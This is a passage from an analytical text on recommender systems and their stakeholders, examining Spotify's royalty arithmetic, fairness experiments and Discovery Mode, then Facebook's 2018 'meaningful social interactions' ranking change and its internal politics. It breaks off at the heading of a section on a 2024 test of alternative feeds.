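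## Music streaming: listeners, artists and the platform's income

Musicians on a streaming service earn according to how often people play their recordings, so they lose income as well as attention when the recommender passes over their songs. Spotify, the largest music streaming service, says in its public explanation of recommendations (updated in March 2026) that it puts listeners' satisfaction first, but that the cost of content, or whether Spotify can make money from it, may sometimes influence what it recommends. Burke and colleagues found an almost identical statement "buried at the bottom" of the page, though they add that even this much openness is rare in the industry.

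### From a play to a payment

Streaming services typically set aside part of their revenue for the owners of recordings and divide it according to each recording's share of all plays:

payment = P × s / S,

where P is the pool of money, s is the number of plays of one recording and S is the number of plays of all recordings. Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play 250 million songs. A song with 100,000 plays earns $400, and the label and distributor may take their cuts before the musician gets anything.

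A better recommender can enlarge the pool by attracting and keeping subscribers. But if the pool stays the same, an extra play for one song reduces what the others earn. If the same subscribers listen to 25 percent more music, every play earns less, and the payment per play in the example falls from 0.40 to 0.32 cents. Water & Music's *How Spotify’s recommendations UX might be pushing down per-stream royalty rates* raises this possibility but adds that total payouts may still rise.

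Ranking purely for listeners can concentrate the money even when songs are almost equally good. Suppose a system has one slot to fill in each of 1,000 listening sessions, and it predicts a 52 percent chance that a listener will enjoy song A and a 50 percent chance for song B. If it always picks A, A gets all 1,000 plays and about 520 are enjoyed. Splitting the slots equally would lower that number to about 510, a loss of 2 percent, and B would get 500 plays instead of none. As with Kiva's loans, always picking A also reinforces itself, because the system collects new data only about A.

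Many people in the industry suspected that Spotify favoured the three major record companies, which used to account for 80 to 90 percent of traditional music sales. *Playlisting Favorites* tested this using the order in which Spotify's editors ranked songs on their New Music Friday playlists in 2017. Editors who give two songs the same rank are predicting similar success for both, so if songs from one kind of label regularly do better than others at the same rank, the editors have been underrating them. The results suggested that the rankings favoured independent labels. However, the test concerned human editors and came before Spotify began offering labels a way to influence its algorithms.

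### How much fairness listeners would tolerate

In 2018 a team at Spotify examined the trade-off between listeners and artists directly. Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, compared rules for choosing which playlist to recommend. They scored each playlist for its relevance to the listener and for its fairness to artists. To measure fairness, they sorted artists into bands by popularity and rewarded playlists that drew on several bands:

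fairness = Σ_k √n_k,

where n_k is the number of artists on the playlist from band k. Nine artists from a single band give a score of √9 = 3, while three artists from each of three bands give 3 × √3, or about 5.2. The square root means that each further artist from the same band adds less. The formula rewards a mix and gives no special help to unknown musicians, since nine obscure artists from one band score exactly the same as nine stars.

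Running an A/B test for every rule would have been expensive, so the team used counterfactual estimation, which predicts from existing records what would have happened under a different rule. It requires records from a system that made some of its choices at random. The basic method works as follows:

1. For each visit, record which playlist the system showed, how likely it was to choose that playlist, and how the listener responded.
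2. Work out which playlist the new rule would have chosen for the same listener.
3. Keep only the visits where the two choices match.
4. Divide each response by the recorded probability, so that responses to rarely shown playlists count for more.
5. Add up the results and divide by the total number of visits, including those that didn't match.

Suppose a system showed one of four playlists, each with probability 1/4, on each of 1,000 visits. The new rule would have chosen the same playlist on 250 of those visits, during which listeners played 600 songs. The estimate for the new rule is (600 / 0.25) / 1,000 = 2.4 songs per visit.

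The method becomes unreliable when the new rule favors playlists that the old system hardly ever showed, because the estimate then depends on only a few visits. It also treats each visit separately, so the result would not show a listener slowly getting bored and cancelling, or an artist building a following over a year.

*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, summarises the outcome for each type of rule:

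| Rule | How it chooses a playlist | Effect on listener satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | Highest relevance | Highest of all |
| Fairness only | Highest fairness | 35% lower |
| Weighted mix | Highest weighted sum of relevance and fairness | No significant fall until fairness has more than 20% of the weight |
| Guaranteed relevance | Fairest playlist above a minimum relevance | Best of the rules that combine both aims |
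| Adaptive | Adjusts the balance to each listener's openness to fairer playlists | Better than using the same balance for everyone |

Very few of the most relevant playlists also had high fairness scores, so a system that ranked only by relevance would rarely select a fair one by chance. The study found that the first steps towards fairness caused little loss, and that the loss depended on the listener, much as Liu and Burke found when they re-ranked Kiva's loans by region. But a 35 percent drop in satisfaction is large, so the survey goes too far in treating the results as a counterexample to the assumption that fairness must reduce relevance. The 20 percent figure applies only to these playlists and to the scales the team used for the two scores.

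The playlists and algorithms of 2018 are out of date, but a later experiment had a similar result. Ungruh et al. (2024) tested several ways to reduce the advantage of popular songs and asked people about the resulting recommendations. Promoting less popular music did not make listeners less satisfied. However, the participants were actively exploring music, and people who want something familiar in the background may be less willing to accept these recommendations. Neither study measured whether any artist earned more.

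### Discovery Mode: exposure in return for royalties

Spotify's Discovery Mode lets artists and labels mark songs as a priority if they accept lower royalties on them. Spotify adds this signal to the algorithms behind personalised listening sessions, which makes the chosen songs more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee it. The company says it recommends only songs that listeners are very likely to enjoy, and that it takes note when people don't engage with them.

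The programme covers only part of the service. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists Radio, Autoplay (which plays similar songs after an album or playlist ends) and the automatically generated Daily, Artist, Mood, Decade and Genre mixes. The programme excludes playlists compiled by Spotify's editors.

Under the current terms, Spotify charges nothing upfront and keeps 30 percent of the recording royalties from every play of a selected song in these contexts, including plays that would have happened anyway. It takes no commission on plays elsewhere. Artists choose songs month by month. The programme is still officially in beta, and a team needs at least 25,000 monthly listeners and three eligible songs to take part. The listener minimum excludes the musicians with the fewest listeners from a tool for finding new ones. To be eligible, a song must have been out for 30 days and have had at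 least 20 plays in the covered contexts in the past 28 days.

Whether an artist gains depends on how many extra plays the signal brings. If a song would otherwise have had b plays in the covered contexts, and Discovery Mode raises that number by a proportion g, the artist breaks even when

0.7 × b × (1 + g) = b,

which gives g = 0.43. Plays have to rise by about 43 percent before the song earns more there than it would have earned without the programme. A smaller rise can still pay off if new listeners go on to play the song elsewhere. For a song with 10,000 plays in these contexts and a 30 percent increase, the artist receives the equivalent of 9,100 full-price plays and needs 900 extra ones outside the programme to make up the difference.

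Artists will find it hard to check this themselves. A campaign automatically includes all versions of a recording, so they have no version outside the campaign for comparison, and a rise in plays could also come from a concert or a popular video. Spotify could isolate the campaign's effect by randomly withholding the signal from some listeners.

A song in Discovery Mode may gain plays that would otherwise have gone to a song that stays out. Suppose two equally appealing songs compete for 200 plays. If only one joins, it gets 150 plays and the other gets 50. If both join, neither has an advantage and each gets 100. The table shows what each song would earn, counted in full-price plays.

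| | Song B stays out | Song B joins |
|---|---|---|
| **Song A stays out** | A 100, B 100 | A 50, B 105 |
| **Song A joins** | A 105, B 50 | A 70, B 70 |

Each artist earns more by joining, whatever the other does. But if both join, both earn less than if neither had, and Spotify keeps the difference. While Spotify was testing the feature, members of the House Judiciary Committee (2021) wrote to its chief executive, Daniel Ek, that the feature might start a "race to the bottom" in which artists felt compelled to accept lower royalties. How far this has happened depends on how many songs take part and how strong the signal is. If the boost were weaker and a song that joined alone got, say, 120 plays, it would earn only 84, so an artist would do better to stay out when the other did too.

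The musician may not be the one who decides whether a track enters Spotify's Discovery Mode. Sepulchral Silence, a music company, tells artists on its help page *Spotify Discovery Mode* that it enters all their eligible tracks automatically and that Spotify requested this. Artists whose catalogue qualifies can manage campaigns themselves through Spotify's tool. Proton, another company, says in its guide *What is Spotify Discovery Mode?* that the commission reduces the royalties of everyone involved, including remixers, the label and the distributor. These parties may disagree about whether the extra exposure is worth the lower royalties, because a musician who sells concert tickets can benefit from a new fan in ways that a distributor can't.

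Listeners are worse off if a song with the priority signal displaces one they would have liked better. Spotify limits this harm by taking account of how people respond, but this helps less in Radio and Autoplay, where people often leave music running while they do something else, such as cooking, and may not skip a mediocre song. Spotify's examples of listener controls include turning off Autoplay and hiding individual tracks, but not removing the influence of Discovery Mode.

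### The lawsuit over "modern payola"

In November 2025 a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued Spotify in New York on behalf of users across the United States, arguing that Discovery Mode was a modern form of payola, the old practice of secretly paying for airplay. Capolongo preferred music outside the mainstream, and she alleged that Spotify's supposedly personal recommendations kept pushing stars such as Drake and Justin Bieber. The complaint asked the court to make Spotify disclose when payment or other commercial interests influence a recommendation, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*.

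In *Capolongo v Spotify Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Koeltl (2026) enforced Spotify's terms of use, which require individual arbitration and forbid class actions, without considering whether the allegations were true. On 30 April 2026 the judge sent Capolongo's own claims to arbitration, permanently dismissed the class claims and put the case on hold. There was still no settlement by July, despite online posts promising subscribers $500. Levine (2026), in *Spotify Payola Class Action*, traces that figure to the damages available under a New York law on false advertising.

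Capolongo's lawyers had estimated the actual loss at between $5 and $21, while filing for arbitration costs $215. Koeltl replied that filing in court costs even more and that the arbitrator can make the loser pay. Still, few listeners will go to that trouble over a few dollars, so a public answer to the question about personalised playlists is less likely. Some may pursue claims with a law firm's help. Labaton Keller Sucharow invited Spotify users to sign up in June, in *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026), but has since closed the offer to new clients.

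Regulators don't face the same obstacle, because they haven't agreed to Spotify's terms. In April 2026 the Texas attorney general began investigating Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. According to FOX 4, the investigation concerns undisclosed deals to improve songs' visibility, playlist placement or ranking. Complete Music Update's *Music streaming services targeted as Texas Attorney General launches payola investigation* mentions continuing criticism of Discovery Mode but says it is unclear which practices the investigation will cover.

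Much of the legal argument will depend on what counts as disclosure. Spotify describes Discovery Mode publicly and warns in its terms, as copied by ConductAtlas, that commercial considerations may influence the selection and placement of content anywhere on the service. But listeners can't tell from this general warning which songs in today's Daily Mix have a priority signal. Spotify could identify them with a label beside each song, without revealing anything about how the rest of the ranking works.

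### What musicians want

Researchers have rarely asked musicians what they consider fair. In interviews published in 2021, artists talked about reaching an audience, the advantage of popular music, and whether a service should try to influence what people listen to. They also raised the lack of transparency and the fragmented way platforms present their work. The 2018 fairness score does not measure most of these concerns. For example, a playlist can mix artists from every popularity band and still present a musician's work badly.

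*Improving Fairness and Transparency for Artists in Music Recommender Systems* reports that artists want the system explained to themselves and to listeners. *How Control and Transparency for Users Could Improve Artist Fairness* followed up with interviews and then a questionnaire for other people in the music industry. Artists often thought that giving listeners more information and control would also make the system fairer to musicians, and the industry professionals agreed that services should tell listeners more. The paper concludes that some goals of listeners and artists support each other. This is plausible for listeners who want to explore but can't find the right setting. But the studies collected opinions and didn't test what listeners do with more control, and some would surely use it to hear more of their favourite stars.

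Artists also compete with each other, so a service can't satisfy them all by treating them as one group. Limiting how many songs it recommends by any one musician helps those with small catalogues and hurts those with hundreds of songs. A quota for local music helps musicians in one country but reduces recommendations for touring bands from abroad. When royalties come from a shared pool, even a measure that most musicians support will reduce someone's income.

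Turning such demands into metrics requires more than interviews. In the focus groups that Smith, Satwani and colleagues held with content creators and dating app users, participants moved from their experiences to goals, definitions and finally metrics. As a music example, suppose a singer loses most recommendations after a year without a new release. The goal might be that a break should not cause lasting damage. One definition of fairness would be that returning artists get as much exposure as similar artists who never stopped, and the metric would be the ratio between the two groups' recommendations per song. Someone still has to decide which artists are "similar". If the comparison uses current popularity, the singer will be compared with less popular artists because of the lost listeners, and the metric will not show the harm.

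### Why companies seldom ask

People who build recommenders often have little room to consult stakeholders. They also have little else to guide them in turning different groups' interests into objectives, according to research on industry practice cited by Burke and colleagues (Smith, Beattie and Cramer studied this subject in 2023). A published list of fairness metrics helps only partly. An engineer can calculate the exposure of each popularity band in an afternoon, but the result doesn't show whether musicians care more about exposure, income or how their work appears.

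Outsiders who might do the consulting instead also lack data. Standard research datasets contain almost nothing about providers, so academics can't realistically calculate how a change in ranking would redistribute revenue. The company has those figures but may hesitate to share them. Burke and colleagues observe that platforms are often reluctant to discuss the interests of anyone but the listener, even when their systems already account for those interests. For example, a platform can't easily explain on a page headed "made for you" that a label accepted lower royalties for one of the songs.

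### How much to tell artists

Companies also have a defensible reason for secrecy, because providers may use what they learn to game the ranking. Website owners have done this to search engines for decades. A musician who knew that a genre label attracted more recommendations might apply it to songs outside that genre, which would hurt listeners and honest competitors. According to Burke and colleagues, sharing results with providers without encouraging such behaviour is an unsolved problem.

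Secrecy doesn't prevent artists from adapting, however. *Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2025) models how listeners, Spotify's recommendations and the owners of recordings respond to each other, and simulates a service that recommends songs at random. Under random recommendations, songs would be 33 seconds longer on average and vary more in length. Shorter songs make commercial sense when a service pays the same for each play regardless of length. Random recommendations would also bring fewer songs to market and leave listeners 4 percent worse off. This suggests that recommenders benefit listeners overall but push musicians towards shorter and more uniform songs. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, since nobody has run such a service.

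Some manipulation requires no knowledge of the algorithm. The rapper RBX sued Spotify for failing to stop bots that play songs automatically and so divert royalties from other artists. A federal judge in California permanently dismissed the case, finding that Spotify had no duty to protect artists from misconduct by third parties (Law360, *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good*). Musicians therefore depend largely on the company's willingness to detect fraud.

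The risk also depends on what the company discloses. Exact weights and thresholds are the most useful to a cheat. Reports on outcomes would help musicians spot unfair treatment while revealing much less about how to exploit the formula. They could cover, for example, how often the system recommended a song, in which contexts, and how many listeners skipped it. Total secrecy tends to favour large labels, which can infer some of the rules by comparing results across thousands of releases, while an independent musician with ten songs can only guess. For Discovery Mode, Spotify could publish the average gain in plays from randomised tests, broken down by size of artist. Musicians could then judge whether they are likely to pass the 43 percent mark, but could not use the figure to deceive the algorithm.

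## Facebook's 2018 change to reward social interaction

In January 2018, Facebook (now Meta) announced that its News Feed, the ranked list of posts people see when they open Facebook, would favour posts that got people talking to each other. Facebook then had more than two billion users. It measured the result with a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders know how MSI worked mainly because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021.

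The News Feed's consumers are the people who read it. Its providers include friends, news publishers and political parties, and the 2018 change deliberately favoured friends over the other providers.

### Well-being and falling engagement

Facebook publicly justified the change with research on well-being, which its researchers Ginsberg and Burke had summarised in *Hard Questions* in December 2017. They distinguished passive use, such as scrolling through posts, from active use, such as exchanging messages with friends. In one experiment, students randomly assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than those assigned to post there or chat with friends. In another study, people who sent and received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness and depression, especially when they were in touch with close friends.

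This research supports conversation with close friends more than it supports comments in general. Ginsberg and Burke noted that broadcasting status updates wasn't enough and that people had to interact one-on-one. They also cited a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, even though liking a post is also an interaction. None of the studies they described tested whether a feed that prompts more comments makes people feel better.

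The other motive was commercial. Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. People had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook's teams never really worked out what caused the decline, but they concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the problem.

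The two motives are partly compatible, since people who feel worse after using an app may stop using it. They conflict when an interaction is unpleasant. An angry argument under a news story helps reverse a decline in comments, but it isn't the kind of interaction the well-being research supported.

Facebook's public announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), acknowledged some of those who would lose from the change. It explained that space in the feed was limited, so more posts from friends and family meant fewer from publishers and businesses. Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, warned that pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most. Facebook would also keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

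### How the points worked

Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A post with 100 likes scores 100 points, while a post with 20 likes and 10 significant comments scores 20 × 1 + 10 × 30 = 320 points, although at most 30 people responded to it.

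Facebook used the points to measure how well the News Feed produced interaction. To raise the total, the ranking system had to predict which posts would lead to interaction. In a simplified version, the system ranks posts by the points it expects from one reader, with a like worth 1 point and a significant comment worth 30. A cousin's photo has a 30 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36. A post about gun control has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65. The gun control post ranks first, although the reader is six times as likely to like the photo.

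Facebook also multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people involved were. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the same documents, gives the multiplier as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was therefore worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points. This reduced the reward for arguments between strangers, but each comment was still worth more than a friend's like.

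Whether a comment was "significant" depended mainly on its length. A comment qualified if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "You are a complete idiot" would count as much as a sympathetic comment of the same length.

Facebook set these weights in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who responded than about the type of response, which supported the use of multipliers. Many placed little value on reshares of their posts, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. A reshare with added text could still earn 30 points.

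The company also analysed experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. This is a sensible way to address a decline in posting, but it doesn't measure whether the feedback benefited the people who posted. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that the survey work seemed limited because the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts and comments.

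### What Facebook learned after the launch

A company spokeswoman told CNN that Facebook had tested the scale at three different strengths on some of its users before launch. But within months, in April 2018, staff found that reliance on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar, pointed out that people in some countries, such as Myanmar, used Facebook more as a news service than as a network of friends.

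Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent on the platform declined, as Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had predicted. Metz, however, cites a November 2019 research note that attributes to MSI an increase in the time people spent looking at their News Feeds during 2018. The two findings may refer to different measures or periods, but neither article gives enough detail to tell.

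The benefits for readers were less clear. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, and these posts were also more trustworthy. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Because people were using Facebook on more days, an evaluation based only on usage would have missed their dissatisfaction.

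Publishers lost readers in the first half of 2018. Compared with the previous six months, the data firm Comscore found that traffic fell 12 percent at ABC News, 13 percent at BuzzFeed, 46 percent at Breitbart and 53 percent at Topix, a site known for local forums. These figures include traffic from every source and have no comparison group, so they don't isolate the effect of MSI. Still, Facebook had warned of such losses, and more than a dozen publishing executives told the Journal that the change had finally convinced them not to rely on Facebook for traffic. Some conservatives suspected that the change had a political purpose. Brad Parscale, who had led Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, thought Facebook was using the word "healthy" as cover for limiting conservative videos.

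In the autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, sent a more specific complaint. A list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" was one of BuzzFeed's most successful posts, with 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

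BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in changing the algorithm, but Facebook's own research supported part of its complaint. In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true across 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and major bad news would attract both clicks and negative comments under any ranking, but it does show that publishers had something to gain from provoking people.

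In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that political parties they had spoken with in several countries had noticed the change too. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80 percent negative because of the algorithm. Spanish parties described a cycle of negative campaigning that they couldn't escape. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

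### How providers changed what the metric meant

An invented example shows why a party might make such a shift. Suppose a typical policy post earns 350 points from 200 likes and 5 significant comments, while an attack on an opponent earns 1,900 points from 100 likes and 60 significant comments. A party that publishes ten posts a week, five of each kind, earns 11,250 points. If it switches to eight attacks and two policy posts, it earns 15,900. Facebook would record a 41 percent rise in meaningful social interaction, although the party's followers would mostly be reading and writing insults.

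This is an example of Goodhart's law in which the providers did much of the optimising. Before 2018, a long comment thread may have been a reasonable sign that a post had started a worthwhile conversation. Once comments brought more exposure, publishers and political parties had a reason to produce whatever attracted comments, and a long thread became a sign that they had succeeded. Reporters at Swedish Radio also changed their work to suit a metric, but editors there had chosen to reward reporting from the scene, whereas Facebook rewarded arguments regardless of what had started them.

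A party may dislike this and still find it hard to stop. If its rivals switch to attacks and it doesn't, they gain exposure at its expense. The Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack opponents harshly but that "you use what works".

Tests on a small share of users are poorly suited to predicting this adaptation. While most people still have the old ranking, publishers have little reason to write for the new one, and users in both test groups see posts drawn from the same supply. That supply changes only after launch, so to detect the change, Facebook needed to track what providers posted over time and ask them why. Its researchers did this about 15 months after launch.

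Evidence on the size of the adaptation is limited. The 80 percent figure is one team's estimate of its own posts, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for a nasty campaign. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish pages about politics and society rose by 43 percent in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. But the clashes could have caused much of that rise, and the period began before Facebook changed its ranking.

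### Downstream MSI

A reshared post can pass from friend to friend until it reaches people who have never heard of its author. Facebook's ranking included a component called "downstream MSI" that raised a post in a reader's feed if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a set of leaked posts by a departing employee, includes the general form of the calculation:

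V = γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream),

where V is the value of showing the post, the upstream term covers the reader who sees it now, and the downstream term covers people it may reach later. An ordinary demotion lowers γ₁, which shrinks the whole score, while lowering γ₂ reduces only the downstream part. Suppose a friend's news has an upstream value of 0.5 and a downstream value of 0.1, while a rumour has 0.3 and 0.6. If both weights are 1, the rumour wins by 0.9 to 0.6. If γ₁ stays at 1 and γ₂ falls to 0.2, the friend's news wins by 0.52 to 0.42. When downstream value counts in full, the reader sees the less suitable post because of how other people are likely to respond to it.

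Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. The company could demote posts that its systems judged harmful, but this often failed. According to documents described by Nieman Lab (2021), a demotion might halve a post's score, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

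Early tests showed that reducing the downstream component for civic and health information limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo about a meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea but didn't think Facebook could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

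MSI therefore constrained attempts to repair the harm it had encouraged. The guardrail in Stray and colleagues' news example limits how much diversity a team may give up for engagement, whereas Facebook's rule protected engagement by limiting how much of it a team could give up to reduce misinformation. Neither the Journal's article nor the quoted part of the memo explains how large a loss counted as "material".

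In late 2020, the departing employee also made a technical case against the reduction. The employee argued that to get the most engagement for a given amount of harmful content, Facebook should penalise posts in proportion to how harmful they were likely to be. Penalising all downstream engagement would also penalise harmless posts that people enjoyed sharing. The employee believed that Facebook still counted downstream engagement in full when it evaluated experiments. If so, engineers would have a reason to find another signal that brought the same clickbait back, because their experiment would look successful.

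The first argument depends on how well the company can recognise harmful posts. Its models were imperfect, so a lower downstream weight would slow the spread of some harmful posts that the models missed. The second argument is a good reason to change the evaluation metric along with the ranking.

### The angry reaction and political posts

Facebook originally counted every reaction emoji, including "love", "haha", "sad" and "angry", as worth five likes. Before the weights caused public controversy, an employee asked whether they would lead to more controversial posts and fewer agreeable ones. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

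The weights were still equal in December 2019, according to an internal note cited by Metz. Facebook later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it told staff that the reaction would soon be worth nothing. The team had also considered 0.5 and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public. The same round of changes removed deleted and single-character comments from the metric. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists other internal proposals to exclude bullying, engagement bait and excessive comments.

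After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change. On these measures, the old weight was not on the Pareto frontier, because Facebook could have reduced harmful content earlier with no visible drop in activity.

The angry reaction was only a small part of the system, however. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry" and that both had the same weight, so "love" promoted far more posts. This is a fair reply to the idea that Facebook singled out anger, but a platform-wide total is weak evidence about political news, where angry reactions may be much more common. Posts also kept earning points from arguments in the comments, whichever emoji people used.

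In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's new head of global affairs, announced that the company would bring political content back to Facebook, Instagram and Threads for people who wanted more of it. Meta would again rank political posts from accounts that people follow much like other posts, using signals such as likes and views. In surveys, users had asked for less politics, but Kaplan argued that the earlier reductions had been too blunt because they applied to everyone.

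### Who could overrule whom

Facebook publicly said it valued engagement, healthy public debate and users' well-being, and different teams worked on each. Teams responsible for public debate could identify a problem and test a solution, but they needed other departments' approval to launch it. Staff nicknamed this review process "Eat Your Veggies" (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020, *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*).

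| Group | Main concern | Power over a proposed ranking fix |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity teams | Misinformation, spam, manipulation | Could propose and test it |
| Engineering managers | Performance of the feed | Had to approve it |
| Public policy | Relations with governments and politicians | Had to approve it; could stop it in practice |
| Communications | Public reputation | Had to approve it; could stop it in practice |
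| Legal and marketing | Legal risk and the product's image | Had to approve it |
| Zuckerberg | The company as a whole | Settled disagreements |
| Users, publishers and parties | Their feeds, income or votes | Could complain or answer surveys |

A 2017 proposal called "Sparing Sharing" aimed to reduce the influence of the most active accounts on ranking. Someone who interacts with 1,500 posts influences the ranking far more than someone who interacts with 15, and the most active accounts were also unusually partisan. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the News Feed integrity team, supported the change. Kaplan and other executives objected that it would be unfair to people who were just enthusiastic, such as a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies. Kaplan later said he didn't remember using that example but confirmed a concern about publishers with keen followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides and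 approved the change, but cut its weight by 80 percent.

The policy team was concerned about political effects as well as engagement. Facebook had found more accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a neutral measure against clickbait affected conservatives more. *Political Influences on Content Policy* describes how staff vetoed a set of changes to group recommendations in July 2020 because the changes might upset political actors before the US election. Facebook has denied withholding News Feed changes because of their effect on any one party, but Cameron and colleagues say in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that internal documents contradict this.

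Some kind of review is defensible. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the process, said that engineers might otherwise let their own politics influence the platform. Kaplan said the aim was to bring discipline and rigour to changes with unpredictable effects. The departing employee agreed that the trade-off was hard but wanted a firewall between those who write content rules and those who deal with governments. Newspapers similarly try to separate their editors from their advertising departments.

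Facebook could also set aside a change that had tested well because it reduced engagement. In late 2020, Facebook trained a model to recognise posts that users would consider "bad for the world" and ranked those posts lower. In a leaked message published by the New York Times, staff wrote that the results were good except that people opened Facebook less often, which led the team to try a different approach.

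Integrity teams won some of these disputes. Facebook penalised publishers that repeatedly shared false news, reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts, and stopped rewarding angry reactions. But Facebook's process lacked the protection that organisers had in the Wikipedia project, where a strong objection from a few stakeholders could block a design. Departments inside Facebook could effectively veto changes, while a Polish political party or an unhappy reader had to rely on an employee to take up their complaint.

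### Meta's defence and the limits of the documents

Meta's strongest reply to the charge that it put profit first is that Zuckerberg announced in advance that people would spend less time on Facebook. A company that cared only about attention would be unlikely to choose such a change, and the August 2018 tests found that time did fall. Facebook (2018) also reported, in its results for the last quarter of 2017, that it had reduced use by about 50 million hours a day. The BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* makes clear that this reduction came before the January announcement and resulted from measures such as showing fewer viral videos, so it isn't evidence about MSI. Time is also only one commercial measure, and the company had been worried about losing comments and daily users, both of which MSI helped.

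Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from autumn 2021, responds to the broader accusation that the change divided society. It argues that political polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media existed, and that polarization has fallen in several countries where social media is popular, which would be surprising if Facebook were its main cause. It also argues that polarizing posts and misinformation spread through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, which have no ranking algorithm. According to the memo, research on well-being drove the change, Facebook kept refining the metric, and hate speech had fallen to about 0.05 percent of what people saw.

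These are good arguments against treating Facebook as the chief cause of polarization, but they are weaker against the narrower claim in the leaked documents that MSI rewarded hostile posts and led some publishers and parties to produce more of them. That claim could be true even in a country where polarization was falling. The hate speech figure doesn't settle it either, because a harsh attack on a political opponent usually doesn't break any rules. The memo also concedes that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

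The documents are good evidence of how Facebook calculated MSI, what its tests found, and what staff told executives, but weaker evidence of what most employees thought. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker explains that anyone at Facebook could post about anything on its internal network, and often did so without knowing much about the subject. The released versions omit names and job titles, so readers may not be able to tell an expert's analysis from a passing comment. Stepanov's account of a meeting with Zuckerberg therefore deserves more weight than an anonymous remark beneath someone else's post.

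None of this material can establish how much MSI changed political attitudes, because it doesn't show how people's views would have developed under the old ranking. A randomised experiment during the 2020 US election, one of several covered in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, found no significant change in polarization when people received a chronological feed. But it compared feeds two years after the MSI launch, when publishers and parties had already adapted.

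## A six-month test of alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X

Facebook's internal tests covered only the rankings that the company was willing to try, and outsiders learned about many of the tests from leaks. During the 2024 US presidential election, a group of mostly academic researchers tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X without the companies' help. Jonathan Stray, who was also first author on *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, led the project. It mainly aimed to reduce affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap shrank slightly, but the data only partly support the subtitle's claim that this happened "without Sacrificing Engagement".

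### Five ways to change a feed

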